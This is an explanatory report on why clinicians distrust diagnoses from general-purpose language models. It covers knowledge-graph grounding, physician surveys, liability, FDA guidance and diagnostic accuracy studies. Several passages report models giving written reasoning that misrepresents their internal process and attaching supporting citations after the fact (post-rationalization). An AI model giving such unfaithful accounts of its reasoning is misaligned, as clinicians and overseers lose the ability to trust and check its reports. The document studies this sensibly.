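# Why clinicians distrust diagnoses from general-purpose language models, and whether medical knowledge graphs address it

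## What does it mean to ground a model's diagnosis in medical knowledge?

Companies train general-purpose language models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, on broad text to produce language on any subject. They were not built for medicine, but they can suggest a diagnosis from a description of a patient. They do this from parametric knowledge, meaning whatever they can state from their trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up. The weights hold no list of sources, so a doctor cannot use them to trace a claim to its source.

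Grounding, the proposed remedy, means tying an answer to retrieved material that a reader can inspect. That material could come from a medical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts joined by labelled relations. Each fact in the graph is a triple, made of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "Addison disease, has finding, darkened skin". In a curated graph, named experts or institutions select, check and update the facts. Software builds other graphs by extracting facts from the literature.

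### How a clinician gets to a diagnosis

A differential diagnosis is the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Take an invented patient:

> A 41-year-old woman has felt weak and tired for five months and has lost 7 kg. Her skin has darkened, especially in the folds and over an old scar. Her blood pressure falls when she stands up. Her blood sodium is low and her potassium is high.

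According to the US National Academies' report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), the clinician usually then compares the patient with stored mental models of diseases. Medical educators call these illness scripts, and *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* describes early cues as activating them automatically. One good match can settle the diagnosis at once, as a bull's-eye rash does for Lyme disease. If several scripts match, the clinician has a list of possible diagnoses, called a differential, and reasons more slowly. For each disease, the clinician works out what the history and examination should show and checks whether the patient has those findings.

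Weakness and weight loss fit too many diseases to help much here, but the dark skin and blood results together suggest Addison disease, in which the adrenal glands fail. *Primary Adrenal Insufficiency (Addison Disease)* (Grossman, 2026), a reference article in the MSD Manual, lists other possible diagnoses. Lung cancer and iron overload can also darken the skin. Heart or liver disease can lower sodium, but those patients are unlikely to have dark skin and high potassium as well. A blood test can then confirm Addison disease if it shows low cortisol and a raised level of ACTH, the pituitary hormone that normally stimulates the adrenals.

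The review *Transforming clinical reasoning* describes diagnosis as a cycle of hypothesis, test and refinement. The cycle is Bayesian in form, though clinicians seldom calculate probabilities. Before settling on a diagnosis, they check that it explains all the signs on its own and fits the patient's circumstances. They can treat without being certain, but they can usually justify what they did, because they accepted or rejected each candidate based on a finding and on an expectation about the disease that a colleague could look up.

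### How a model gets to one

An article on DocCheck, a website for health professionals, argues that a language model only calculates the next probable word, cannot think logically, and should therefore never be used for differential diagnosis. Language models do generate text by predicting the next word, but that fact is a poor guide to the computation behind each prediction.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku processed one medical case and published the results on the Transformer Circuits Thread. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under the right ribs, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model answered visual disturbances. Inside the model, the researchers found features (patterns of activity they could match to concepts) for the pregnancy and the blood pressure.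 These activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned, and, more weakly, features for gallbladder and bile duct disease. The preeclampsia features then activated features for symptoms that would confirm it. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

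That looks a lot like a clinician's differential, but it is a single textbook case, and the researchers call their diagram a partial account. A doctor reading the answer sees only the model's written reasoning, which the same researchers warn often misrepresents the internal process. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports that models that reached accurate diagnoses did not reason in measurably more similar ways about clinically similar cases than about dissimilar ones. Asking the model for a reference does not help much either, because the reference can be a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. In another example from the Anthropic work, the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper he did not write.

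### Three answers to the same patient

The wording of the three answers below is invented, like the patient. The passage and the triples behind the second and third are real.

From the model alone:

> Addison disease is the most likely diagnosis. Darkened skin with low sodium and high potassium is a classic combination. Iron overload and lung cancer are also worth considering.

An endocrinologist will recognise this answer as right, but a GP who has never seen a case can only look everything up, because the answer offers no place to start.

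For the second answer, software first searches a medical reference work and gives the model what it finds. This is retrieval-augmented generation, here with text:

> Addison disease is the most likely diagnosis. Low sodium and high potassium are typical (MSD Manual, Key Points). Iron overload and lung cancer can also darken the skin (MSD Manual, Differential diagnosis).

Now the GP can open the article, find the sentences and see whether they match the answer. The GP can also see that Ashley Grossman of Oxford wrote it, that a second named physician reviewed it and that it was last updated in May 2026.

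The third answer rests on triples. They come from GARD's *Autoimmune primary adrenal insufficiency*, a record kept by the US government's information centre on rare diseases, which covers the commonest form of Addison disease:

A model that grounds its diagnosis in medical knowledge might answer that Addison disease is most likely and list the facts it used, with their source. For example, it could cite Orphanet 85138, which lists darkened skin and weight loss as findings in 80–99% of patients with autoimmune Addison disease, and high potassium in 30–79%.

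Here the GP can check each fact separately. Each one has a frequency and an identifier that links to Orphanet, a database of rare diseases. Each finding also has a code in a standard vocabulary, so "darkened skin" and "hyperpigmentation" count as the same thing.

Text retrieval typically cuts documents into chunks and picks those closest in meaning to the question, while graph retrieval identifies the concepts in the patient's notes and follows the relations that lead out from them. Text keeps exceptions, such as the point in Grossman's article that adrenal failure caused by the pituitary gland does not darken the skin. A doctor would want to know this, and the three triples leave it out. But the doctor has to read the prose and work out which sentence supports which claim, and a badly placed break between chunks can separate a statement from its exception.

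Another gap in the triples is that they give the percentage of patients with a disease who have a finding, while diagnosis needs the percentage of people with the finding who have the disease. Grossman gives the prevalence of Addison disease in European countries as 10 to 22 cases per 100,000 people. At the top figure, if 90% of patients have darkened skin, that makes about 20 people per 100,000. If one person in a thousand has darkened skin for some other reason, that adds 100 more. Darkened skin alone would then indicate Addison disease in about one case in six. The blood results raise those odds a great deal, but in the third answer the model still has to combine the evidence itself.

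The list of triples shows what the model received, but not whether or how the model used it. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, 2025) describes a case in which the graph system supplied a path to a specific drug allergy for a patient whose notes recorded no known drug allergies. The system also supplied a path to cirrhosis of the liver, the correct diagnosis, but the model (GPT-3.5, an older model) left it out. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes an explanation written after the fact from an execution record, which shows the facts and rules that produced a conclusion. Triples pasted into a prompt fall somewhere between the two.

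### Correctness, provenance and faithfulness

An answer is correct if it matches the truth, which in diagnosis is usually the condition the patient turns out to have. Provenance is the record of where a fact came from, who checked it and when. W3C PROV is a standard vocabulary for such records, but the records vary a lot. In the example above, the text passage has better provenance than the triples because the article lists an author, a reviewer and a date, while each finding in the GARD record has only an Orphanet identifier.

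Faithfulness is the degree to which the retrieved material supports the answer. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) shows how evaluators measure it separately from correctness. A model splits the answer into statements. To score faithfulness, it labels each statement against the retrieved context. To score correctness, it compares the statements with a reference answer and counts those the reference supports, those it doesn't, and the reference statements that the answer missed. The two scores can come apart, and *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes that an answer can be correct while its citations fail to support its claims. For instance:

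> Her dark skin and high potassium point to Addison disease (MSD Manual, section on hydrocortisone doses).

A model might correctly diagnose Addison disease in a patient with dark skin and cite a real source on the disease, but a passage about doses does not show that dark skin is a sign of it. An answer can also be faithful to its source and still be false, as it would be if a graph wrongly listed low potassium as a finding in Addison disease and the model repeated it.

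Researchers also use "grounding" to mean that the model relied on the source for its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct when the document supports the statement, and faithful only when the model relied on the document. A model can choose an answer from what it learned in training and then attach a source that happens to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalization. A doctor cannot detect this by checking the source, because the source does support the answer.

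### The claim in three links

The case for graph grounding is a chain:

1. Clinicians hold back from model diagnoses because they cannot trace the answers.
2. A curated graph makes the answers traceable and more reliable.
3. Physicians will therefore adopt tools built on such graphs.

In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) argue that the obstacle to clinicians' use of these models is verification rather than accuracy. Models already pass medical exams, but "clinicians will not act on a recommendation they cannot verify". A neurologist choosing between two similar muscle-weakness diseases has to trace each claim, confirm that the evidence supports it and judge how far to trust the system's confidence, because the wrong choice means the wrong immunotherapy. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a typical answer contains 28 clinical claims, which would take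 about 70 minutes to check by hand. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, a study with 37 physicians, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also list opaque model reasoning among the things that can undermine trust.

The argument for using a knowledge graph is that experts can check a fact once for all later users and correct it in one place. A DocCheck author takes this furthest, claiming that the risk of hallucination drops massively when the graph supplies the facts and the model only turns them into readable language. The author then moves directly to predicting that physicians who use such tools will replace those who refuse AI.

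Clinicians might have other reasons to hold back, such as liability or lack of time, in which case better tracing would leave most of their reluctance in place. A graph might also make answers traceable without making them more accurate. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same 36 neuromuscular scenarios in three ways. They scored how many of the expected clinical features each answer covered and what share of its claims carried a checkable PubMed identifier (the number of a paper in the main medical literature database).

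| What the model received | Expected features covered | Claims with a checkable identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 74% | 0% |
| Scenario and text passages | 69% | 0% |
| Scenario and graph facts | 72% | 37% |

The differences in coverage are within the margin of error, so the graph improved traceability but not content. The researchers also removed the citation details from the text passages and left them in the graph facts, so the zero for text is weak evidence about text retrieval in general. A passage that comes with its author and date, like Grossman's, is traceable. Expert sources supplied only 101 of the graph's 6,316 relations, and language models extracted the rest from abstracts, so the graph was mostly not curated. The researchers estimate that the graph cuts checking time by 50 to 64%, but that still leaves 25 to 35 minutes of checking for a consultation they assume lasts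 15 minutes.

Doctors could adopt language models for diagnosis even if the models aren't grounded in medical knowledge. The DocCheck article cites a survey in which about 81% of US physicians already use AI in their work, though that covers far more than diagnosis. But patients need appropriate reliance, meaning that doctors accept a tool's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The known danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. A list of sourced facts may help a doctor catch a wrong diagnosis, but it may also make that diagnosis look well documented.

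## Do clinicians distrust these tools, and what reasons do they give?

The case for graph grounding assumes that clinicians hold back from using model diagnoses because they cannot trace the answers. Surveys partly support the idea that they hold back, since few US physicians use AI to help with diagnosis and many worry about it, though the number who use it is growing. There is much less evidence that traceability is the reason. Physicians asked what matters most rank accuracy, validation and legal liability highest, and a traceable source does not come first in any of the surveys below.

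### How many physicians use AI for diagnosis

The DocCheck article's figure of about 81% matches the headline number in the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body for US doctors. The AMA ran the survey from 15 January to 2 February 2026, after earlier rounds in 2023 and 2024. The 1,692 physicians who responded had a median of 20 years in practice, and a quarter worked in primary care. Participation was voluntary, so physicians interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, and nobody checked the answers against what the respondents' practices had installed.

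The AMA asked physicians which of 17 listed uses of AI they currently incorporate into their practice, and 1,342 answered.

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure what the practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
| None | 62% | 34% | 19% |

The 81% is the 72% plus the 9%, so it includes physicians who don't know which AI tools their practice has and may use none of them. In one chart the AMA labels the total "any awareness or use", but its summary describes more than 80% of physicians as current users. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), a story for the AMA's news service, calls 81% a "use rate" that has more than doubled since 2023. On a like-for-like basis, use rose from 38% to 72%, which is slightly less than double. Part of that rise may come from changes to the questionnaire, because in 2026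 the AMA lengthened the list of uses from 15 to 17 and began to count partial responses.

The most common use is summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes follow at 30%. Only 17% use AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

It is hard to tell from the 17% how many physicians use language models for diagnosis, because the question covers any kind of AI. A physician whose software flags suspicious scans could tick the same box as one who types symptoms into ChatGPT. And a physician who asks a model to summarise the research on adrenal failure, with a particular patient in mind, may tick only the box for summaries, so the 39% who ticked that box probably include some who use language models for diagnosis.

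Physicians also expect to use AI more for diagnosis. Among those who thought assistive diagnosis relevant to their practice, 45% already used it or expected to start by the end of 2026. Physicians expect AI to help most with diagnostic ability and work efficiency, so their reluctance doesn't come from a general belief that AI will be bad at diagnosis.

### What physicians say about trusting it

Physicians are fairly positive when asked about AI in general. In the AMA survey, 76% saw an advantage for their ability to care for patients, 37% were more excited than concerned, and another 40% were equally excited and concerned. They express more worry when asked about trust and diagnosis.

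epocrates, a company that makes a medical reference app, surveyed clinicians and reports that 82% cited lack of trust as a problem. Among those who actively used AI, it was 89%. The company takes this to mean that most clinicians do not trust AI outputs. But a clinician can call lack of trust a problem for the profession without feeling it personally, so the 82% probably overstates how many distrust the outputs themselves.

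athenahealth's *When physicians and patients view AI in different ways* gives figures closer to diagnosis. They come from research that United States of Care (2025), a health policy non-profit, did with athenahealth, which sells medical records software. Of the physicians, 58% worried about overreliance on AI for diagnosis and 53% about the risk of improper diagnosis. The biggest worry was the loss of human interaction in care, at 61%, which no amount of sourcing would fix. Physicians were most comfortable with AI for administration, patient education and documentation, and far fewer supported using it to determine diagnoses.

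How much physicians object seems to depend on whether they or the AI makes the decision. Axios' *Majority of doctors worry about AI driving clinical decisions, survey shows* (2023) describes an older survey in which 65% of doctors were concerned that AI could replace their clinical judgment, while 56% were enthusiastic about AI in a supporting role, such as offering possible diagnoses to supplement their own. Doctors' trust therefore differs between a tool that adds a disease to their differential and one that makes the diagnosis, and a survey that asks about "AI for diagnosis" doesn't separate the two.

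Two studies focus on language models. *Physician Perspectives on Large Language Models in Health Care* (2025) surveyed 306 physicians at two US academic medical centres between May and July 2024, so the answers predate every current model. Only one centre gave its staff access to a language model. About 64% of the physicians used language models, but only eight recommended them to patients. The researchers recruited through department heads and asked participants to pass the survey on, which may have drawn in people who already had opinions about language models.

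The other study comes from Moscow, where the city's health department has been piloting a chatbot inside its medical records system. The chatbot runs on two Russian language models, YandexGPT and GigaChat. *Development and Validation of the ATRAI Questionnaire* (Reshetnikov, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 562 physicians and clinical directors in the pilot. Even with the tool built into their software, 28% did not use language models in their clinical work, 39% used them occasionally and 33% used them regularly.

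Users in Moscow had a clearly more positive attitude than non-users, while users in the epocrates survey were more likely than non-users to cite lack of trust. Both can be true because a doctor who uses a model every day sees more of its mistakes and can still want to keep it. The epocrates users complained about things one learns from experience, such as hallucinations, inconsistent performance and errors in documentation. The Moscow result doesn't show that use creates trust, since physicians who already liked the idea may have been the ones who tried it.

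### Using a tool without trusting it

Stated distrust is a poor predictor of whether doctors use a tool. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of physicians in the AMA survey who used AI for at least one purpose rose by half, while worries about errors, privacy and liability stayed common. Wolters Kluwer's *Do patients trust AI in healthcare enough to use it?* cites a survey in which 40% of healthcare professionals had come across unauthorised AI tools at work and nearly 20% admitted using them.

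This is less contradictory than it looks, because a doctor can use a model's answer without relying on it. For the woman with weakness and dark skin in the previous section, a GP might ask a model for a list of possible diagnoses, see Addison disease on it, and order a cortisol test. The test settles whether she has it, so the GP doesn't have to trust the model. Asking for suggestions carries little risk when a later step will catch the bad ones, but it becomes dangerous when the model leaves out the right disease and the GP takes the list as complete.

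In a literature review, *Novelty to necessity*, Beltrani, Giannini and colleagues (2026) report that many physicians give up on language models after brief use because the tools seem to add complexity. They attribute this to the "review burden", the effort of checking each output, which often cancels out the time saved. They recommend that a clinician be required to check any differential diagnosis (their "amber zone") and that autonomous diagnosis be prohibited (their "red zone") unless the model is a certified medical device.

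The time it takes to review a model's answers is probably the best argument for traceability in this literature. A doctor may be willing to use an answer but not to spend twenty minutes confirming it. If a source beside each claim makes checking faster, more doctors might keep using the tool, even if they trust it no more than before.

### The reasons they give

When physicians in the study of two academic centres ranked criteria for judging a language model, accuracy came first in every specialty, with a median rank of 1. The worry about improper diagnosis in the athenahealth figures is the same concern. Neither finding measures how often models get diagnoses wrong, and a doctor's impression of that may be years out of date.

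Validation means collecting evidence in advance that a tool works. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians said it was important that a trusted entity validates a tool's safety and efficacy and monitors them over time, the highest figure the AMA reports for any of the 21 factors it tested. Only 48% said it was important that leaders in their practice or specialty recommend a tool, and 44% that other physicians they know use it. When the AMA asked 422 physicians what evidence they look for when deciding whether to use a tool, half chose peer-reviewed literature and 40% chose US clinical trials.

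General-purpose models are hard to validate because they keep changing. Nahm, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in a viewpoint article, *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, that companies routinely retire model versions within months, so a hospital that has tested a tool built on one version has to test it again on the next. A study that took a year to run and publish may describe a model that is no longer available.

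Privacy comes close behind validation, and 86% of physicians in the AMA survey called data privacy assurances important. Privacy matters more for general-purpose models than for most medical software because using one usually means sending text to a company's servers. US privacy law (HIPAA) allows this if the company signs an agreement to protect patient data, but Nahm and colleagues argue that the clinic then depends on the company's data policies. The AMA found that 71% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provides.

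Doctors worry more about others losing skills than about losing their own. In the AMA survey, 88% were at least mildly concerned about loss of skill, and 70% were somewhat or very concerned about it among current students and residents, but only 28% were that concerned about their own skills. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 74% of clinicians expect "deskilling" to be one of the greatest risks of overreliance on AI. The company has something to gain from these worries because it sells UpToDate, an expert-written reference work that competes with general-purpose chatbots. Answers that can be traced to their sources might help doctors keep their skills if they read those sources, but a doctor who only glances at them would still lose practice.

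Distrust of the companies that make these tools is the reason with the least data behind it. *Doctors distrust tech companies to regulate clinical AI* (Yesil, 2026), a short blog post by a physician, describes clinicians who adopt generative AI for administrative work but deeply distrust its makers to regulate themselves. The AMA measured this only indirectly, by asking physicians how they would like to receive AI training. Training from the AI companies came last, at 14%.

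The remaining reason, lack of transparency about sources, is the one on which the case for graphs depends. epocrates found that lack of transparency was a common concern, and that clinicians who used AI wanted more reassurance about "source transparency", liability and clear limits on when to use it. The company's account gives no percentage for this. Reshetnikov and colleagues also state in their introduction that source traceability is important for physicians' trust, but they base this on earlier literature. Their own questionnaire covered matters such as the topics on which physicians trust a model and their expected workload and salary, but did not measure how much a cited source matters.

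| Reason | What physicians answered | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Accuracy has a median rank of 1 | *Physician Perspectives on Large Language Models in Health Care* |
| Errors | 53% worry about improper diagnosis | athenahealth |
| Lack of validation | 88% call validation important | AMA |
| Privacy | 86% call assurances important | AMA |
| Legal liability | 31% rank clear liability rules first of seven regulatory actions | AMA |
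| Loss of skill | 88% at least mildly concerned | AMA |
| No traceable source | Common concern, no percentage | epocrates |
| Distrust of vendors | 14% want training from AI companies | AMA |

The percentages don't rank the reasons against each other, because each comes from a different question. A respondent can call privacy important without giving up anything else, whereas a ranking forces a choice. Still, traceability does not come first in any of them. A traceable source is not among the AMA's five top requirements, which are validation, privacy, a channel for reporting problems, malpractice cover and integration with the records system.

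Doctors who rank accuracy first may still care about sources. They need some way to tell whether an answer is accurate, and checking its source is one way to do that.

Validation can also build trust, and medicine often gets by without knowing the reason behind a result. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. If trials showed that a model's diagnoses improved patients' outcomes, many doctors might accept them without sources. But a trial gives an average. A model that is right nine times in ten is still wrong about some patients, and a GP cannot tell from the trial whether the patient in the room is one of them. The GP might be able to tell from a source, but none of these surveys tested whether doctors would actually use sources in this way.

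Physicians seem to worry less when their own institution supplies the tool. At the academic centre that provided a language model, 49% of physicians reported high concern about liability, against 67% at the centre that did not. The AMA's privacy figures differ in the same direction, 42% against 71%. The two centres may differ in other respects, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds up, a hospital could relieve two of the most common worries by vetting and licensing an ordinary model, without changing how the model finds its facts.

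### Who is liable

The AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks had the best average rank, and 31% of physicians ranked them first. Monitoring of tools after release came next. In a 2025 survey by the equipment maker Philips, reported by TechTarget, many health professionals also wanted clarity about legal liability and guidelines on when to use the technology.

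In the US, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the physician fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent physician would have done in the same circumstances, and that this caused harm. The test applies to the physician's conduct, whatever the software suggested.

Suppose a model suggests depression for the patient with dark skin, low sodium and high potassium. The GP prescribes an antidepressant, and a week later the patient collapses from adrenal failure. A court would ask whether a competent GP would have tested for Addison disease given those findings. If so, the GP would probably be liable, and the model's suggestion would be a poor defence.

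Now suppose the model correctly suggests Addison disease and the GP ignores it. The GP is again likely to be liable if a competent colleague would have ordered the test, and the patient's lawyer may now have a record of the suggestion. If the signs were so faint that most GPs would have missed them, the GP has a good defence, because following ordinary practice usually meets the legal standard of care.

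Following a model's unusual advice is risky for a doctor if the advice turns out to be wrong, while ignoring it is usually safe even if it turns out to be right. This gives doctors a reason to use a model only to confirm what they would have done anyway. That could change if consulting a model becomes normal practice, because the standard of care may come to include it, and a doctor who didn't consult one would have to explain why.

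A hospital can share the liability as the doctor's employer, or because it chose the tool carelessly. The developer is harder to hold liable. A claim against it may depend on whether a court treats the software as a product, and companies that sell general-purpose models usually warn users not to rely on them for medical advice.

Provider groups want companies to take more responsibility for the AI tools they make. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes their lobbying of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The groups argue that companies should be responsible for the tools' safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate them.

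Beltrani and colleagues trace this to physicians' fear of becoming "liability sinks", held responsible for outputs they can neither fully interpret nor override in time. They also report a debate over whether responsibility should stay with the individual clinician or extend to developers and institutions. Some scholars argue that insisting on a human decision could harm patients when AI performs better than doctors at a task. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which over half of Americans were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them.

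Traceable sources could help or hurt a doctor in court. They make it easier to catch a wrong answer before it does harm, and to show afterwards that the decision had a basis. But if the answer cited a passage on hydrocortisone doses as evidence about dark skin, and the GP never opened it, the patient's lawyer can point out that one click would have exposed the problem.

### The FDA's condition on reviewing the basis

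US device law already contains a version of the traceability argument. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on a section of the 21st Century Cures Act, enacted in December 2016, that excludes some software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment.
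2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently.

The fourth condition is meant to ensure that the professional does not "rely primarily" on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient, according to the statute, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy. Software that fails a condition can count as a device, and the FDA can then require evidence that it is safe and effective.

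The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), replaced that version on 29 January. Previously, software had to give a list of recommendations to stay outside device regulation. Hooper Lundy explains that the FDA now will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

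The FDA has also changed how it treats software for time-critical decisions, which it used to consider as failing the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, explains that the FDA now considers urgency under the fourth condition, because a professional in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. The National Law Review, a legal news site, adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. A tool that helps a GP investigate a patient's five months of tiredness therefore has a better chance of qualifying than one that tells an emergency team how to treat a patient in adrenal collapse. Covington notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical", and that the revised guidance contains little about AI.

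According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that a tool's software or labelling include the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. A general-purpose model fits these recommendations badly because it has no particular patient population and its maker did not build it for diagnosis. The guidance is also written for software aimed at health professionals, so it hardly addresses consumer chatbots, even when a GP uses one.

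A graph-grounded tool fits better, but a list of triples does not obviously satisfy the condition. A GP can independently review the facts but not the reasoning, because the list does not show how the model used them. And if checking takes as long as Ahmed and colleagues estimated, even with a graph, hardly any doctor would have time to review the basis, even if the tool made it possible in principle.

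Software that lets doctors review the basis for its diagnoses, and meets the other three conditions, falls outside device regulation, so the FDA does not check whether those diagnoses are right. Yet 88% of physicians in the AMA survey called validation by a trusted entity important. A company that builds a fully traceable tool may therefore be less obliged to provide the evidence doctors most want than a company whose tool is a black box. Someone else, such as a hospital or a professional society, would have to test the traceable tool.

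The FDA may change its approach. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on risk assessment, evidence before release and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and device companies sent hundreds of comments. The AMA called for oversight in proportion to risk.

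The discussion paper asks for feedback and does not replace the January guidance. It suggests sorting tools differently, by how independently a device acts and how consequential an incorrect output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports the idea but wants the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. A tool that suggests diagnoses to a doctor would rank low on independence and high on consequences, since a missed case of Addison disease can kill. By these criteria, showing a source matters only to the extent that it helps the doctor catch the mistake.

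## How accurate are general-purpose models at diagnosis, and can they justify their answers?

Physicians put accuracy first when they judge a language model, and the evidence on accuracy has changed quickly. Given a written case, recent models name the right diagnosis more often than most of the physicians who took the same test. They do worse when they have to gather the facts themselves, and their written explanations don't reliably reflect how they reached the answer.

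### Models against physicians on the same cases

Four studies cover different kinds of cases and successive generations of models. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models with 22 gastroenterologists on 67 hard cases with digestive symptoms. The researchers took the cases from Chinese casebooks and dropped any they could find online. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 models from 2024, including one on the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston.

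*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and 42 orthopaedic physicians on 40 written cases, each describing a different rare disease that orthopaedic surgeons may meet. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested models and eight physicians on 150 primary care cases, in which they questioned a simulated patient in Polish.

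| Study | Cases | Models | Models right | Physicians right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 67 hard cases | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of seven | 49% | 24% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 76 emergency patients at triage | o1 | 67% | 55% and 50% |
| Li and colleagues | 40 rare diseases | Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% each | 59% senior, 42% intermediate |
| Nkansah and colleagues | 150 simulated consultations | Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79%, 74%, 71%, 67% | 57% |

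The emergency figures count a right or very close diagnosis on the list of suggestions, while the others count only the main diagnosis.

The emergency experiment is the closest of the four to practice. The researchers gave o1 and two senior physicians the information recorded by three points in a patient's care (triage, the emergency doctor's assessment, and admission) and asked for a differential diagnosis at each point. Two other senior physicians graded the lists without knowing who wrote them. One grader could not tell whether o1 or a physician had written the list in 84% of cases, and the other could not tell in 94%. o1's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. At admission, o1 scored 82% and the physicians scored 79% and 70%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. The grades are rough, since the two graders gave the same score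 only 54% of the time.

The physicians' scores depend a lot on what they can look up and how far the case is from their own field. In the study of digestive symptoms, gastroenterologists were right in 38% of answers when they consulted a book, a search engine or a colleague, and in 19% when they didn't. Only 25 of the 67 cases were digestive diseases. On those, the best gastroenterologist got 64% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 45%, although that gap could be chance. On the other 42, the model got 51% and the gastroenterologists averaged 20%. Much of the models' advantage seems to come from breadth, which is also why they do so well on rare diseases. A surgeon who sees a given disease once in a career would normally refer the patient or look it up. When the orthopaedic physicians saw a model's suggestions, their scores rose, but even the senior ones (83%) scored lower than the model alone.

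The Polish study is a better guide to common illness, because its conditions were chosen by how often Polish health services report them. It also needs the most caution. Six of its nine authors list an affiliation with the company behind Doctorina, a medical product that the study tested and that scored highest, at 82%. The physicians worked through 30 cases each in one session of about six hours, without references. Separate reviewers graded the physicians and the general-purpose models, and they could see whose answers they were grading.

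When the Polish physicians missed the correct diagnosis, they often named one from the case's list of reasonable alternatives. Their score rose from 57% to 85% when graders accepted those answers too. That was higher than the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol (82%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (79%), but lower than those of Claude Opus 5 (90%) and Kimi K3 (91%).

A model might also do well because the case was in its training data. Brodeur and colleagues tested for this using 143 diagnostic puzzle cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. o1-preview, the early version of o1, listed the correct diagnosis among its possibilities in 80% of the cases published before its training cutoff and 74% of those published after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

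Some results in the Science paper favour the model less clearly. On 20 teaching cases, o1-preview listed the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss about as often as physicians did. The largest gap was on five cases about what to do next for the patient, where o1-preview scored 89% and physicians with ordinary resources scored 34%. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd, argues that this gap cannot be clearly attributed to the model being better than physicians. The physicians' scores came from an earlier study, and there were only five cases.

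Such evidence is also slow to appear in journals. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the first version of the Science paper, appeared sixteen months before the journal version, and OpenAI had replaced o1 by the time the journal version came out.

### A written case is not a patient

The description of the invented woman with Addison disease already mentions the dark skin over an old scar and the drop in blood pressure when she stands up. A real patient might say only that she is tired, and her GP would have to notice her skin, ask about her weight and think to measure her blood pressure again after she stood up. Whoever writes a case knows the answer and tends to include the facts that lead to it. Brodeur and colleagues accept that tidy cases may overstate how well models would do with messy records.

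Nearly every test case also contains a disease to find, but many tired people have nothing that a blood test would detect. A model that suggests rare diseases too readily loses few marks on a test set of 40 rare diseases, but in a GP's surgery it would send many healthy people for tests.

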